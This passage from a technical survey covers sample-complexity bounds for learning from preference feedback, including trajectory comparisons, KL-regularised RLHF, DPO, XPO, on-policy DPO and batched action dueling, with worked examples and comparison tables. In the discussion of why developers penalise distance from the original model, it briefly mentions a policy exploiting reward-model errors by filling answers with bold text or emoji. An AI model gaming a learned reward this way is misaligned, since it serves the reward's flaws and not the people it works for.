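K^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))).

With ν = 2.5 and one dimension, this rate is K^0.70, and halving the average regret takes about 10 times as many rounds. With five dimensions it is K^0.92, and halving the average regret takes 4,096 times as many. The rate approaches √K only for very smooth functions.

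The problem is difficult partly because random noise from a kernel model is rougher than the functions the model describes, so the usual bounds on the complexity of value functions do not apply. Pavlovic and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each noise function is close to a smooth one. They leave open whether the rate is optimal. When rewards are visible, the best known methods divide the space into small regions and learn each one separately. A learner that gets one label per trajectory cannot do this because it does not know in advance which regions the trajectory will pass through.

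### Identifying the best policy

If only the final policy matters, the learner can ignore regret during training. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that starts with an offline set of comparisons and can then ask for K more. Its algorithm, PSPL, uses the offline data to form a posterior distribution over rewards and transitions. It then draws two models from the posterior each round and compares the best policy for each, as in dueling posterior sampling. After the last round, it outputs the best policy for the most probable model.

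For a fixed offline dataset, the final policy's shortfall after K comparisons, averaged over the prior, is at most on the order of √(S²AH³/K). On the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons are therefore enough for a shortfall of ε, or 2 million for 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1. Unlike the other bounds for Bradley-Terry preferences, this one does not contain κ. The bound also shrinks exponentially as the offline dataset grows and the judge becomes more expert.

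These claims are hard to reconcile with the preference model. The judge answers according to a personal estimate of the reward, which differs from the true reward by a random error. Even with unlimited answers, the learner can recover only that estimate, so the shortfall should level off above zero. If the judge instead knew the true reward and always picked the better trajectory, the answers still might not determine the best policy when transitions are random. The rate without κ appears to hold only under conditions that the theorem does not state.

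Agnihotri and colleagues also give a practical version that replaces exact posterior sampling with randomly perturbed fits to the data. On two small control tasks, this version had lower regret than both dueling posterior sampling and the algorithm of Pacchiano, Saha and Lee. The test against the latter is uneven because that algorithm received none of the 1,000 offline comparisons.

### Choosing questions within a fixed dataset

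A learner with many recorded trajectories but no labels and no further access to the environment can still choose which pairs to show the judge. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose pairs that are informative about the best policy, since an accurate reward estimate is of little use in parts of the environment that a good policy never visits.

OPRIDE trains several reward functions on resampled versions of the labels, then a value function V_i for each. It selects the trajectories and value functions that maximise

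|(V_i(τ_1) − V_j(τ_1)) − (V_i(τ_2) − V_j(τ_2))|.

Suppose one value function gives two trajectories values of 8 and 7, and another gives them 4 and 3. The functions disagree by 4 about each trajectory but agree that the first is better by 1, so the expression is zero. If the first function instead gives 8 and 5 and the second gives 4 and 6, the first trajectory is better by 3 under one function and worse by 2 under the other. The expression is then 5, and the judge's answer will favour one function over the other.

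The theorem bounds the shortfall by the sum of two errors. The first falls as 1/√N with the number of recorded trajectories N and depends on how well they cover a good policy. The second falls as 1/√K with the number of comparisons K, so asking for more comparisons cannot make up for poor coverage. The second error also scales with √κ and the square root of the eluder dimension, so the number of comparisons needed grows as κ, compared with κ² for REGIME. But the theorem covers an algorithm that chooses two policies and draws a new trajectory from each, while OPRIDE itself selects pairs of trajectories already in the dataset.

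With ten questions per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for the best alternative. The choice of questions mattered a lot on some tasks. On a peg-insertion task, OPRIDE scored 79.0, while otherwise similar methods scored 13.8 with random questions and 9.7 with questions on which the reward functions disagreed.

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so the recorded data must supply much of the information about how to act. On a pushing task, the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 when every reward was zero, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE. On a sweeping task, the scores were 29.0 and 78.5. These results from Yang and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen questions can help, but how much they help depends on the task and the dataset.

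### The bounds side by side

The table omits constants, logarithms and the sizes of feature and coefficient vectors. For PR-LSVI and PROSTO, it converts regret into the amount of data needed for an average shortfall of ε and keeps only the leading term. "Episodes" can mean either single runs or pairs of runs, since the two counts differ by at most a factor of 2.

| Algorithm | Setting | Episodes | Comparisons | Dependence on H and κ | Computable? |
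|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling posterior sampling | Finitely many states | Asymptotic guarantee only | One per pair of runs | No finite-time bound | Yes |
| Backward search (Xu and colleagues) | Finitely many states, better policies win more often | About S/ε per comparison | H²SA/ε² | H² in comparisons; a win-rate margin replaces κ | Yes |
| Optimistic pairs (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee) | Finitely many states, linear reward | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | Same as episodes | κ²; powers of H omitted | No efficient method known |
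| REGIME | Finitely many states, linear reward | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² | H⁵ and κ² in comparisons | No efficient method known |
| REGIME for linear processes | Linear reward and transitions | (d⁵ × log of policy class + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² | H⁹ in exploration, H⁵ and κ² in comparisons | No efficient method known |
| REGIME with action comparisons | Known transitions, linear advantage | Same as comparisons | κ²d²/ε² | H³ in total; κ depends on the largest advantage | No efficient method known |
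| PR-LSVI | Linear reward and transitions | κd⁶/ε² | κ²d⁵/ε² | H⁵ and κ in episodes, κ² in comparisons | Yes, in polynomial time |
| PSPL | Finitely many states, prior and offline data | S²A/ε² | Same as episodes | H³; no κ in the stated bound | Approximate version only |
| PROSTO | Smooth reward and transitions | 1/ε^3.4 (ν = 2.5, one dimension) to 1/ε¹² (five dimensions) | One per round | κH^2.5 raised to the same power as 1/ε | Yes, in polynomial time |
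| OPRIDE | Fixed set of unlabelled trajectories | None after the dataset | κ × eluder dimension × log of reward class / ε² | κ, and one factor of the effective horizon | Practical version only, which the theorem does not cover |

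## Why do some bounds need 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε²?

The finite-time bounds in the last section all grow at least as fast as 1/ε². Since 2024, researchers have proved bounds for RLHF that grow only as 1/ε. These theorems model the judge's answers in the same way, but the learner maximises a different objective, the KL-regularised one, which developers of language models use to keep a policy close to the model they started from.

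### The regularised objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, the regularised value of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. This divergence is zero when π equals the reference policy π_ref and grows as the two move apart, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective is

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

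where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and substitute it into J(π). The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative. So π⋆ is the best policy, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly β KL(π ‖ π⋆).

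Suppose response A has reward 1, response B has reward 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With β = 1, π⋆ picks A with probability 0.73 and has a regularised value of 0.62. The reference policy has a value of 0.5, and always picking A has a value of only 1 − log 2 = 0.31 because the penalty outweighs the extra reward. With β = 0.1, π⋆ picks A with probability 0.99995.

### Why a small error costs so little

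A learner with an estimated reward r̂ can put it into the formula for π⋆ to get a policy π̂. Write Δ = r̂ − r for the error. Since π̂ is π⋆ reweighted by exp(Δ/β), its shortfall is

β KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆) = β log E[exp(−(Δ − E[Δ])/β)],

with both averages taken over responses from π̂. Now expand the exponential. The first-order term vanishes because Δ − E[Δ] averages to zero, so for small errors the shortfall is about

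Var(Δ)/(2β).

The loss is therefore proportional to the square of the reward error. An error of order 1/√n causes a loss of about 1/(βn), so about 1/(βε) comparisons are enough to reduce the loss to ε. An equal error in every reward has no variance and causes no loss, so it does not matter that comparisons cannot determine a constant shift in the rewards.

In the example with β = 1, overestimating A's reward by 0.1 raises its probability from 0.731 to 0.750 and results in a loss of 0.00095. Overestimating it by 0.01 results in a loss of about 0.00001. Without the penalty, a learner that always picks the response with the higher estimated reward can lose far more. If two rewards differ by 0.09, an error of 0.1 can make it pick the worse response every time and lose 0.09.

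*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gave the first 1/ε bounds for regularised bandits, with ratings or comparisons. Earlier proofs added the errors in the estimated values of π⋆ and π̂. In the example these errors are 0.073 and 0.075, and their sum is more than 150 times the actual loss. The errors nearly cancel in the actual loss because they enter it with opposite signs and the two policies are nearly the same.

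### How many comparisons the faster bounds require

The method of Zhao and colleagues has two stages.

1. The learner draws responses from the reference policy, fits a reward to the judge's comparisons, and computes the best policy for that reward.
2. It draws new responses from this policy, fits the reward again to all the comparisons, and outputs the best policy for the new estimate.

The first stage only has to reduce the reward error below about β for every response. The first policy then gives every response nearly the same probability, up to a constant factor, as the final one does, so the second stage collects data where accuracy matters. For rewards between 0 and B, the two stages together need about

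e^B log(|R|/δ) × [D²/β² + 1/(βε)]

comparisons. D² measures how well the reference policy covers all responses and can be as low as order d for a linear reward. The factor e^B is roughly κ. With β = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and D² = 10, the bracket is 11,000, whereas 1/ε² is a million. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some problems need on the order of log|R| times the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², so the faster rate is available only when ε is below β.

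With a fixed dataset, covering π⋆ is enough to need only on the order of 1/ε samples. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) prove this for a pessimistic learner in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, even when judges randomly reverse some of their answers for privacy. If 73 per cent of answers are truthful, the learner needs about 4.7 times as many comparisons as without this privacy protection, but the shortfall still falls as 1/n.

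### Logarithmic regret

If the loss in round t is about 1/t instead of 1/√t, regret grows as log T instead of √T. Over a million rounds, the sum of 1/t is about 14 and the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, achieve this with an optimistic algorithm, KL-UCB, that adds an uncertainty bonus to r̂ before putting it into the formula for π⋆. Its regret is of order

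(d/β) log(|R|T/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension. They assume that the learner sees a noisy reward for each response and say that the result extends readily to preferences, without giving a proof. Wu and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for comparisons, also with an optimistic algorithm.

The bonus is unnecessary when β is large enough. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the judge compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy each round, and the learner puts the maximum-likelihood reward into the formula without adding a bonus. This would be risky without regularisation, because a greedy learner can stop trying a response after a few unlucky results. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy of the form above gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its reference probability. For a response that the reference policy gives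 1 per cent of the time, this guarantees a probability of at least 0.37 per cent when β = 1, but only about one in 2.2 million when β = 0.1. The same approach works for regularised games, where no reward function explains the preferences.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from this bound. Their proof has three steps.

1. The loss in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under a policy that lies between π̂ and π⋆.
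2. This policy's probabilities are at most e^(2/β) times those of any earlier policy, so the earlier data also control its error. The squared errors over the t − 1 earlier rounds add up to at most a logarithm, which makes the average of order 1/(t − 1).
3. Summing over rounds gives regret of order (1/β) e^(2/β) log T log(|R|T/δ).

The order is the same for rewards and for Bradley-Terry comparisons.

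The eluder dimension can disappear even in the earlier example of a prize hidden in one of many boxes, because missing the prize matters little when β is large. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes, the prize is worth 1, and the reference policy opens a box at random. With β = 1, the best policy opens the right box only 0.27 per cent of the time, and opening boxes at random falls 0.0007 short of the best regularised value. With β = 0.1, the best policy opens the right box 96 per cent of the time, so finding the prize matters again.

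The greedy bound is therefore better than the optimistic one only under strong regularisation, when e^(2/β) log T is below d. For a million rounds, this requires β above about 0.47 if d is 1,000, and above about 0.18 if d is a million. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small simulation with visible rewards, three prompts and three responses. Greedy sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB at large and moderate β, but higher regret when β was very small.

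### What happens when regularisation is weak

As β approaches zero, the objective approaches plain reward, so the fast rate can't hold for every β. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out where it stops for K options with separate, visible rewards. A version of KL-UCB has regularised regret of order

- √(KT log T) if β is below √(K/T)
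- (K/β) log²T if β is above √(K/T)

They also prove lower bounds of order √(KT) and (K/β) log T, so both rates are nearly the best possible.

For 10 options and a million rounds, K/β and √(KT) are equal at about β = 0.003. At β = 0.1, K/β is only 100, while √(KT) is about 3,200. But including the logarithms raises the K/β bound to about 19,000 and the √(KT) bound to about 12,000, so the theorem doesn't yet show any benefit from regularisation. After 10¹² rounds, the K/β bound is about 76,000 and the √(KT) bound is about 17 million.

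Ji and colleagues warn that low regularised regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret. In the example with responses A and B and β = 1, a learner that plays π⋆ from the start has zero regularised regret. But it still picks B 27 per cent of the time, so its ordinary regret is about 270,000 over a million rounds.

### Many steps

In a multi-step process, the regularised objective subtracts the penalty at every step, and the best policy reweights each action by exp(Q⋆/β), where Q⋆ is the best regularised value achievable after that action. Zhao and colleagues extend KL-UCB to this setting, assuming Bellman completeness and an observed reward at each step. To bound the regret, they replace the learned policy with the best one, one step at a time. The loss from each replacement is at most 1/β times the squared sum of the later errors. Squaring a sum of up to H errors contributes one factor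 of H, and adding the losses from the H replacements contributes another. For values between 0 and 1, the regret is of order (H²d/β) log T, where d is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the H steps.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, finds the exact dependence on the horizon in a simpler setting. Episodes end after each step with probability 1/H, so their average length is H. The learner knows every reward in advance and has a simulator that it can start from any state and action. There is no judge and no exploration, so the result covers only the cost of learning the transitions. That cost is

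SAH³ / (ε max(ε, β))

simulated steps, up to logarithms. Liu proves upper and lower bounds of this order when ε is small compared with H and H²/β.

With 20 states, 5 actions, H = 10, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 10 million steps, while the unregularised rate SAH³/ε² gives a billion. If ε is above β, the two formulas are the same. The learner samples every state and action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and computes the regularised optimum for the estimated process, so it doesn't need a special algorithm.

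Earlier 1/ε guarantees with a simulator had a factor of H⁵. A direct version of the quadratic argument gives H⁴, because each squared error in Q⋆ is of order H³/N after N samples per state and action, and an episode passes through about H states. Liu removes a factor of H by showing that the error in Q⋆ at one state already includes the errors at the states that follow, so adding up the full error at every state counts the same errors repeatedly.

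The remaining H³ comes partly from episodes that visit the same state many times, because one wrong transition probability then affects the total at every visit. In Liu's simulations of a small process with loops, the loss grew as H^3.02. When he replaced each loop with a chain of distinct states, the theoretical constant grew only as H^2.06.

### Data from the reference policy

A developer may have no data except recorded runs of the reference policy. With deterministic transitions and H steps that each earn at most 1, these runs cover the best policy well if β is large. When we multiply the reweighting factors along a trajectory, the values of intermediate states cancel, so no trajectory is more than e^(H/β) times as likely under π⋆ as under π_ref. For H = 10 and β = 14, this factor is about 2.

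When transitions are random, the cancellation fails for the same reason as the identity behind direct preference optimisation. An earlier analysis multiplied the largest possible ratio at every step and obtained e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 2,600 for the same numbers. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves that coverage instead follows a power law, in which an event with probability p under π⋆ has probability at least a constant times p^(1 + cH/β) in the data. If cH/β were 0.5, an event that occurs once in 100 episodes under π⋆ might occur about once in 1,000 recorded episodes.

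This can worsen the dependence on ε. For data that cover π⋆ with concentrability C, Liu proves a lower bound of order SACH³/(ε max(ε, β)). A pessimistic algorithm matches it when β is at least 1.4H and the rule for choosing which states and actions to sample does not depend on the unknown process. If the reference policy generates the data and nothing more is known about coverage, the guarantee for the same range of β grows as (1/ε)^(1 + cH/β), where c > 0. All these results assume that the learner sees the rewards.

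Liu also gives examples where the greedy estimate fails on reference data. If there are many actions and the data contain each one only a few times, some will look good by luck, and a small β makes the learner choose them almost exclusively. This can happen when β is below roughly H/log n, where n is the number of recorded steps. These examples don't contradict the greedy sampling theorems, because e^(H/β) is then larger than n and the exponential factors in the theorems make their bounds useless.

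### Comparisons of whole trajectories

For text generation, the bandit theorems give the 1/ε rate for comparisons of complete responses. With random transitions, the known bounds for comparisons are weaker. Zhao and colleagues list a 2024 result by Xiong and colleagues for the regularised objective with trajectory-level rewards. It needs order 1/ε samples to learn the transitions, but order 1/ε² to learn the reward from comparisons. They also list XPO, which covers deterministic transitions and needs order 1/ε² samples. PROSTO, the algorithm of Pavlovic and colleagues for comparisons of trajectories, maximises reward without regularisation. Wu and colleagues leave regularised RLHF in Markov decision processes to future work.

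A faster rate for trajectory comparisons seems plausible, because the quadratic argument does not depend on the source of the reward estimate. One of Liu's lemmas for offline data bounds the shortfall by 2/β times the mean squared error in a trajectory's total reward, and the judge's answers depend on these totals. But the lemma assumes that the learner underestimates the reward at every step, and trajectory comparisons do not determine how the total reward is divided among steps. The learner would also have to estimate the transitions, and κ would still grow exponentially with the range of the total reward.

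### Does the fast rate help with plain reward?

Suppose a developer wants a policy within ε of the highest plain reward and uses the penalty only as a means to that end. Let the reference policy give the best response with probability 1/C. A policy that always gives that response has a regularised value equal to the response's reward minus β log C, and the regularised value of π⋆ is at least as high. Since the penalty never raises a policy's value, the expected plain reward of π⋆ is within β log C of the maximum.

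The actual loss can be close to this bound. Take β = 0.1 and C = 1,000, and suppose the best response has reward 1 and the only alternative has reward 0.31. The alternative is initially 999 times as likely, and the reweighting makes the two almost equally likely. A learner that finds π⋆ exactly therefore still loses about 0.35 in plain reward, and more comparisons would not reduce that loss.

The developer therefore has to lower β along with ε. One way is to allow ε/2 for errors in learning and ε/2 for the penalty, which requires β = ε/(2 log C). The table uses C = 1,000 and omits constants, logarithms of the class size and κ. Its last two columns use the lower β.

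| Target ε | Comparisons at fixed β = 0.1 (regularised objective only) | β needed for plain reward | 1/(β × ε/2) | 1/(ε/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.0072 | 2,800 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.00072 | 280,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 0.000072 | 28 million | 4 million |

Making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many comparisons if β is fixed, but a hundred times as many, by either formula, if β shrinks with ε. Since β is then below ε, the ordinary 1/ε² rate is also the smaller of the two. The same happens in problems with many steps. Liu notes that with a uniform reference policy, the regularised optimum is within βH log A of the unregularised one, so β has to be about ε/(H log A), and the bound is again SAH³/ε².

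In some easier problems, regularisation loses little plain reward. If A earns 1, B earns 0 and the reference policy picks each equally often, the loss in plain reward at β = 0.1 is only 0.00005. But when the gap is known to be this large, a few dozen comparisons are enough to identify A without regularisation.

The 1/ε rate is therefore useful to a developer who wants the regularised optimum for its own sake, which depends on why they use the penalty. One reason is that a policy trained on a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that fills its answers with bold text or emoji. This justifies penalising distance from the original model while the reward estimate is poor, but the theorems define the objective with the true reward, which has no such errors. Another reason is that training can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure.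 In that case, staying close to the original model has value even when the reward is known exactly, so a fixed β makes sense.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that regularisation helps explain why large language models improve with tens of thousands of samples, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning usually needs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regularisation, because the language models have already learned most of what they need during pre-training, while many of the older deep reinforcement learning systems were trained from scratch.

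## Can a near-optimal policy be found without a reward model?

Most of the methods so far fit a reward function to the judge's answers and then search for a policy that does well under it. Developers of language models often skip the first stage, because training in several stages takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to implementation details. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward function. Action dueling chooses actions by how often they win comparisons, without estimating rewards at all.

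### The policy as a reward function

DPO uses the closed-form optimum of the KL-regularised objective in reverse, to get the reward difference between two responses from the policy's probabilities. It searches for the policy π that minimises

−Σ log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the winner of a comparison and y⁻ the loser. With β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's predicts a win rate of only 53 per cent. To predict 73 per cent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, the policy has to change the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

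The identity behind this loss also holds over many steps if transitions are deterministic. Let Q⋆ and V⋆ be the best regularised values after an action and from a state. At each step, the best policy satisfies

β log[π⋆(a_h | s_h)/π_ref(a_h | s_h)] = Q⋆(s_h, a_h) − V⋆(s_h).

With deterministic transitions, Q⋆(s_h, a_h) is the step's reward plus V⋆(s_(h+1)). When we sum Q⋆(s_h, a_h) − V⋆(s_h) over the steps, the intermediate values cancel, leaving r(τ) − V⋆(s_1). Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, even when the starting state is random and the learner does not know the transitions in advance.

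When transitions are random, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and DPO attributes lucky or unlucky outcomes to the action. In the earlier example, the choice is between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble with an average reward of 1.5. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each option equally often, the optimal regularised policy chooses the gamble 99 per cent of the time. The policy that DPO learns from unlimited comparisons chooses it only 33 per cent of the time, because the gamble loses slightly more than half its comparisons.

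Language models that call software tools fall between these cases. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives a multi-turn version of DPO with an error term that depends on the randomness of the tool's replies. The term is zero if the conversation so far determines the next reply, as with a code interpreter that always gives the same output for the same program. A human user's replies would not meet this condition.

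### Does skipping the reward model save data?

Fitting a reward model and then optimising it gives the same policy as DPO when the policy class contains exactly the regularised optima of the candidate rewards. In that case, replacing each reward with its optimal policy turns the reward likelihood into the DPO loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites a result of this kind. Any statistical difference between the two methods must come from a mismatch between the reward and policy classes, or from how each method uses β.

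Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study such a mismatch in a contextual bandit with a fixed dataset. The reward is linear in d_R features, and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Leaving out κ and coverage factors, the shortfall in plain reward after n comparisons is of order

- √(d_R/n) for a learner that fits a reward first
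- d_P/(βn) for DPO

Both methods also lose up to β times the divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. A learner with a reward model can make this loss negligible by choosing a tiny β, but DPO cannot because the other term in its shortfall grows as β shrinks. DPO does best with a β of about √(d_P/n), which makes its shortfall about √(d_P/n). To reach a shortfall of ε, a learner with a reward model therefore needs on the order of d_R/ε² comparisons, and DPO needs on the order of d_P/ε².

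Suppose a robot works in a building with 100 rooms, each with four exits, and earns an unknown number of points per letter and another unknown number per parcel. The reward has two unknown numbers, while a table of exit probabilities has 300. At ε = 0.1, the two expressions are 200 and 30,000. Nika and colleagues extend their analysis to deterministic multi-step processes because they expect larger differences between the two dimensions there. DPO could narrow the gap by searching only the policies that are optimal for some pair of point values, but finding those policies requires the planning that DPO is meant to avoid.

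Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO does better at a fixed β once n is much larger than the number of features, since 1/n falls faster than 1/√n. This advantage seems to come from their analysis, because the quadratic argument in the last section applies to any estimated reward. The regularised shortfall of the reward-based method therefore also falls as 1/(βn) when its policy class contains the optimum for the estimated reward.

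The two theorems make different realizability assumptions. The reward-based theorem requires the true reward to be linear in the reward features. The DPO theorem also requires the reference policy to lie in the policy class and every reward feature to be a linear combination of policy features, so that the class contains the regularised optimum.

If the best linear reward is wrong by up to e, the reward-based bound includes an extra 2e that more data cannot remove. For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace this with a term of order β KL(π_θ ‖ π⋆), where π_θ is the best policy in the class, and argue that it vanishes as β shrinks. But β KL(π_θ ‖ π⋆) is exactly how far π_θ falls short of the regularised optimum, so it vanishes only if the policy class contains nearly optimal policies. Xie and colleagues note that a policy class containing π⋆ also implies a reward class containing the true reward.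 DPO can therefore avoid the error of an overly simple reward model if the policy is flexible enough.

### What fresh samples add

The comparison above uses a fixed dataset for both methods. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for any learner, with or without a reward model, whose comparisons all use responses from the original model. They study a contextual bandit in which the policy's log-probabilities are those of the original model plus a linear function of d features, and they measure error in the coefficients of that function.

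Let R be the distance between the original model's coefficients and the target's. Define a policy's coverage of the target as the largest ratio, over feature directions, of the variance under the target to the variance under that policy. Let C(r) be the worst (largest) coverage among policies within distance r of the target. On the hardest problems, an offline learner needs order C(R)/ε² comparisons to estimate the coefficients to within ε. For example, if the original model gives some response with probability 1/10,000, only about one pair in 5,000 contains it. The other pairs contain no information about it, so rare responses multiply the number of comparisons needed.

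An on-policy learner avoids most of this sample requirement by drawing pairs of responses from its current policy. In each round, it obtains the judge's answers on a new batch of pairs and fits DPO to them, keeping the original model as the reference throughout. Kim and colleagues show that the squared error after a round is at most proportional to C(r)/n, where r is the error before the round and n is the batch size. As the policy improves, its samples become more informative, which helps the next round improve it further.

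For example, let C(r) = e^(2r), the general upper bound on coverage. Suppose the initial error is 4 and the first batch is large enough to reduce the error bound to 2. Three more rounds with batches of the same size reduce the bound to 0.27, then 0.048, then 0.038. Four such batches from the original model would reduce it only to 1. After the fourth round, coverage is almost ideal, and reducing the error much further requires larger batches. If the batches were a quarter of the size, the bound would still be 4 after the first round, so the argument would not guarantee any progress.

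On-policy DPO needs a total of about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With C(R) = 10,000 and R = 5, this is 39,000 comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 250,000 at ε = 0.01, compared with 1 million and 100 million from the offline expression. Kim and colleagues describe an exponential separation in overhead, meaning that the factor multiplying C(R) is log(R/ε) instead of 1/ε². The total still grows as 1/ε² once ε is small. The result assumes that the range of the rewards does not grow with R, and that the target policy's responses vary in every feature direction.

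Under a stronger condition on how fast coverage improves, the learner can make the number of rounds independent of ε by using large batches at the beginning and end and smaller ones in between. Kim and colleagues also give a method that needs only two rounds and order dR²/ε² comparisons, regardless of C(R). It takes half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to cover all feature directions. For a language model, computing that distribution would involve every possible response to every prompt.

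### Exploration with XPO

On-policy sampling still needs a first batch of about C(R) comparisons, because the learner has to see a rare response before it can favour it. Xie and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, where the reference policy almost never gives the better response. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces has a regularised shortfall of at least 1/8 for the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

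Their algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to DPO. Each round has three steps.

1. The learner draws a prompt, one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. The judge compares them.
3. The learner chooses the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all comparisons so far plus α Σ log π(τ̃_i), where the τ̃_i are the reference policy's past responses.

The added term favours policies that give those past responses a low probability. This is a form of optimism because the earlier identity can be rearranged to V⋆(s_1) = r(τ) − β log[π⋆(τ)/π_ref(τ)]. If a policy gives known responses a low probability, its implied value for the prompt is high, which amounts to a guess that better responses exist elsewhere. In the two-response example, the first comparisons usually compare the common response with itself. Every policy has the same DPO loss on such a pair, so online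 DPO learns nothing from the judge's answer. The added term still moves XPO towards the untested response.

For total rewards between 0 and R_max, the theorem gives an ε-optimal policy for the regularised objective after about

(V_max + R_max)² e^(4R_max) C_cov log(|Π|/δ)/ε²

comparisons, ignoring logarithms of the number of rounds. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V_max limits the reward differences that they can imply. C_cov is coverability measured over whole trajectories. With R_max = V_max = 1, C_cov = 10, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 3.7 million. (The exponential factor is roughly κ⁴ for large ranges. The proof converts win rates to rewards over differences of up to 2R_max; stopping at R_max + 1 would reduce it to about κ².)

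The bound contains no explicit e^(1/β), so it remains useful when β is small, and it does not require the reference policy to cover good responses. It does require Bradley-Terry preferences, deterministic transitions, and a policy class that contains the regularised optimum. Each candidate policy's log-probability for a trajectory must also be within V_max/β of the reference policy's. Xie and colleagues expect that methods based on DPO cannot replace trajectory coverability with the weaker state-action version. The two versions are equal for text generation.

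Chen and colleagues found that drawing the second response from a weak reference policy can make comparisons uninformative. But drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when β is small. A more general version of XPO can draw the second response from a mixture of all past policies.

Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training an eight-billion-parameter language model on three large rounds of comparisons labelled by another model. The XPO-trained model scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. They caution that retraining with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be noise.

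### Dueling actions when transitions are random

Comparing actions directly can work with random transitions because it does not rely on the DPO identity. The backward search of Xu and colleagues compares actions this way but assumes that better policies win more often. Zhang and colleagues use batches of trajectories so that the better action wins more often even when single comparisons favour the worse one.

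Suppose one action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns 0.9, while another always earns 1. The first has a higher average reward, 1.81, but wins only one noiseless comparison in ten. Suppose the judge instead compares the average rewards of two batches of M runs, one batch per action. For M up to 90, the first action wins whenever at least one of its runs earns 10, which has probability 1 − 0.9^M. The table shows how the number of samples needed to identify the better action varies with M, ignoring constants. The margin is the win rate minus one half.

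| Runs per batch, M | Better action wins | Comparisons, 1/margin² | Episodes, M/margin² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Identifies the wrong action | Identifies the wrong action |
| 7 | 52% | 2,100 | 15,000 |
| 20 | 88% | 7 | 140 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4 | 200 |

Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar problem and found the same pattern. Batches of two and four led to the wrong policy. With larger batches, the learner found the best policy, and the number of episodes it used fell and then rose as the batch size increased.

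Their algorithm, BSAD, starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h, it does the following.

1. It explores without rewards or judgements to reach the different states at step h about as often as the process allows.
2. In each state, it picks an action that could still be the best and runs M episodes that take this action, then follow the policy already found for later steps.
3. It picks the challenger with the best plausible win rate against that action and runs M episodes in the same way.
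4. The judge sees both batches from step h onwards and names the one with the higher average reward.
5. Once one action in every state has a win rate confidently above one half against each alternative, the learner keeps those actions and moves to step h − 1.

The two batches start from the same state and use the same later policy, so on average they differ only because of the action at step h. The judge makes no errors in this model, and all the randomness comes from the trajectories. The judge's answers still reveal more than the order of the rewards, because comparing averages requires weighing one large success against many small losses.

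The reward need not be a sum over steps, but some deterministic policy has to be the best from every state at every step. Under that assumption, BSAD finds the exact best policy with high probability after about

H³SA³M log(1/δ)/(m²p²)

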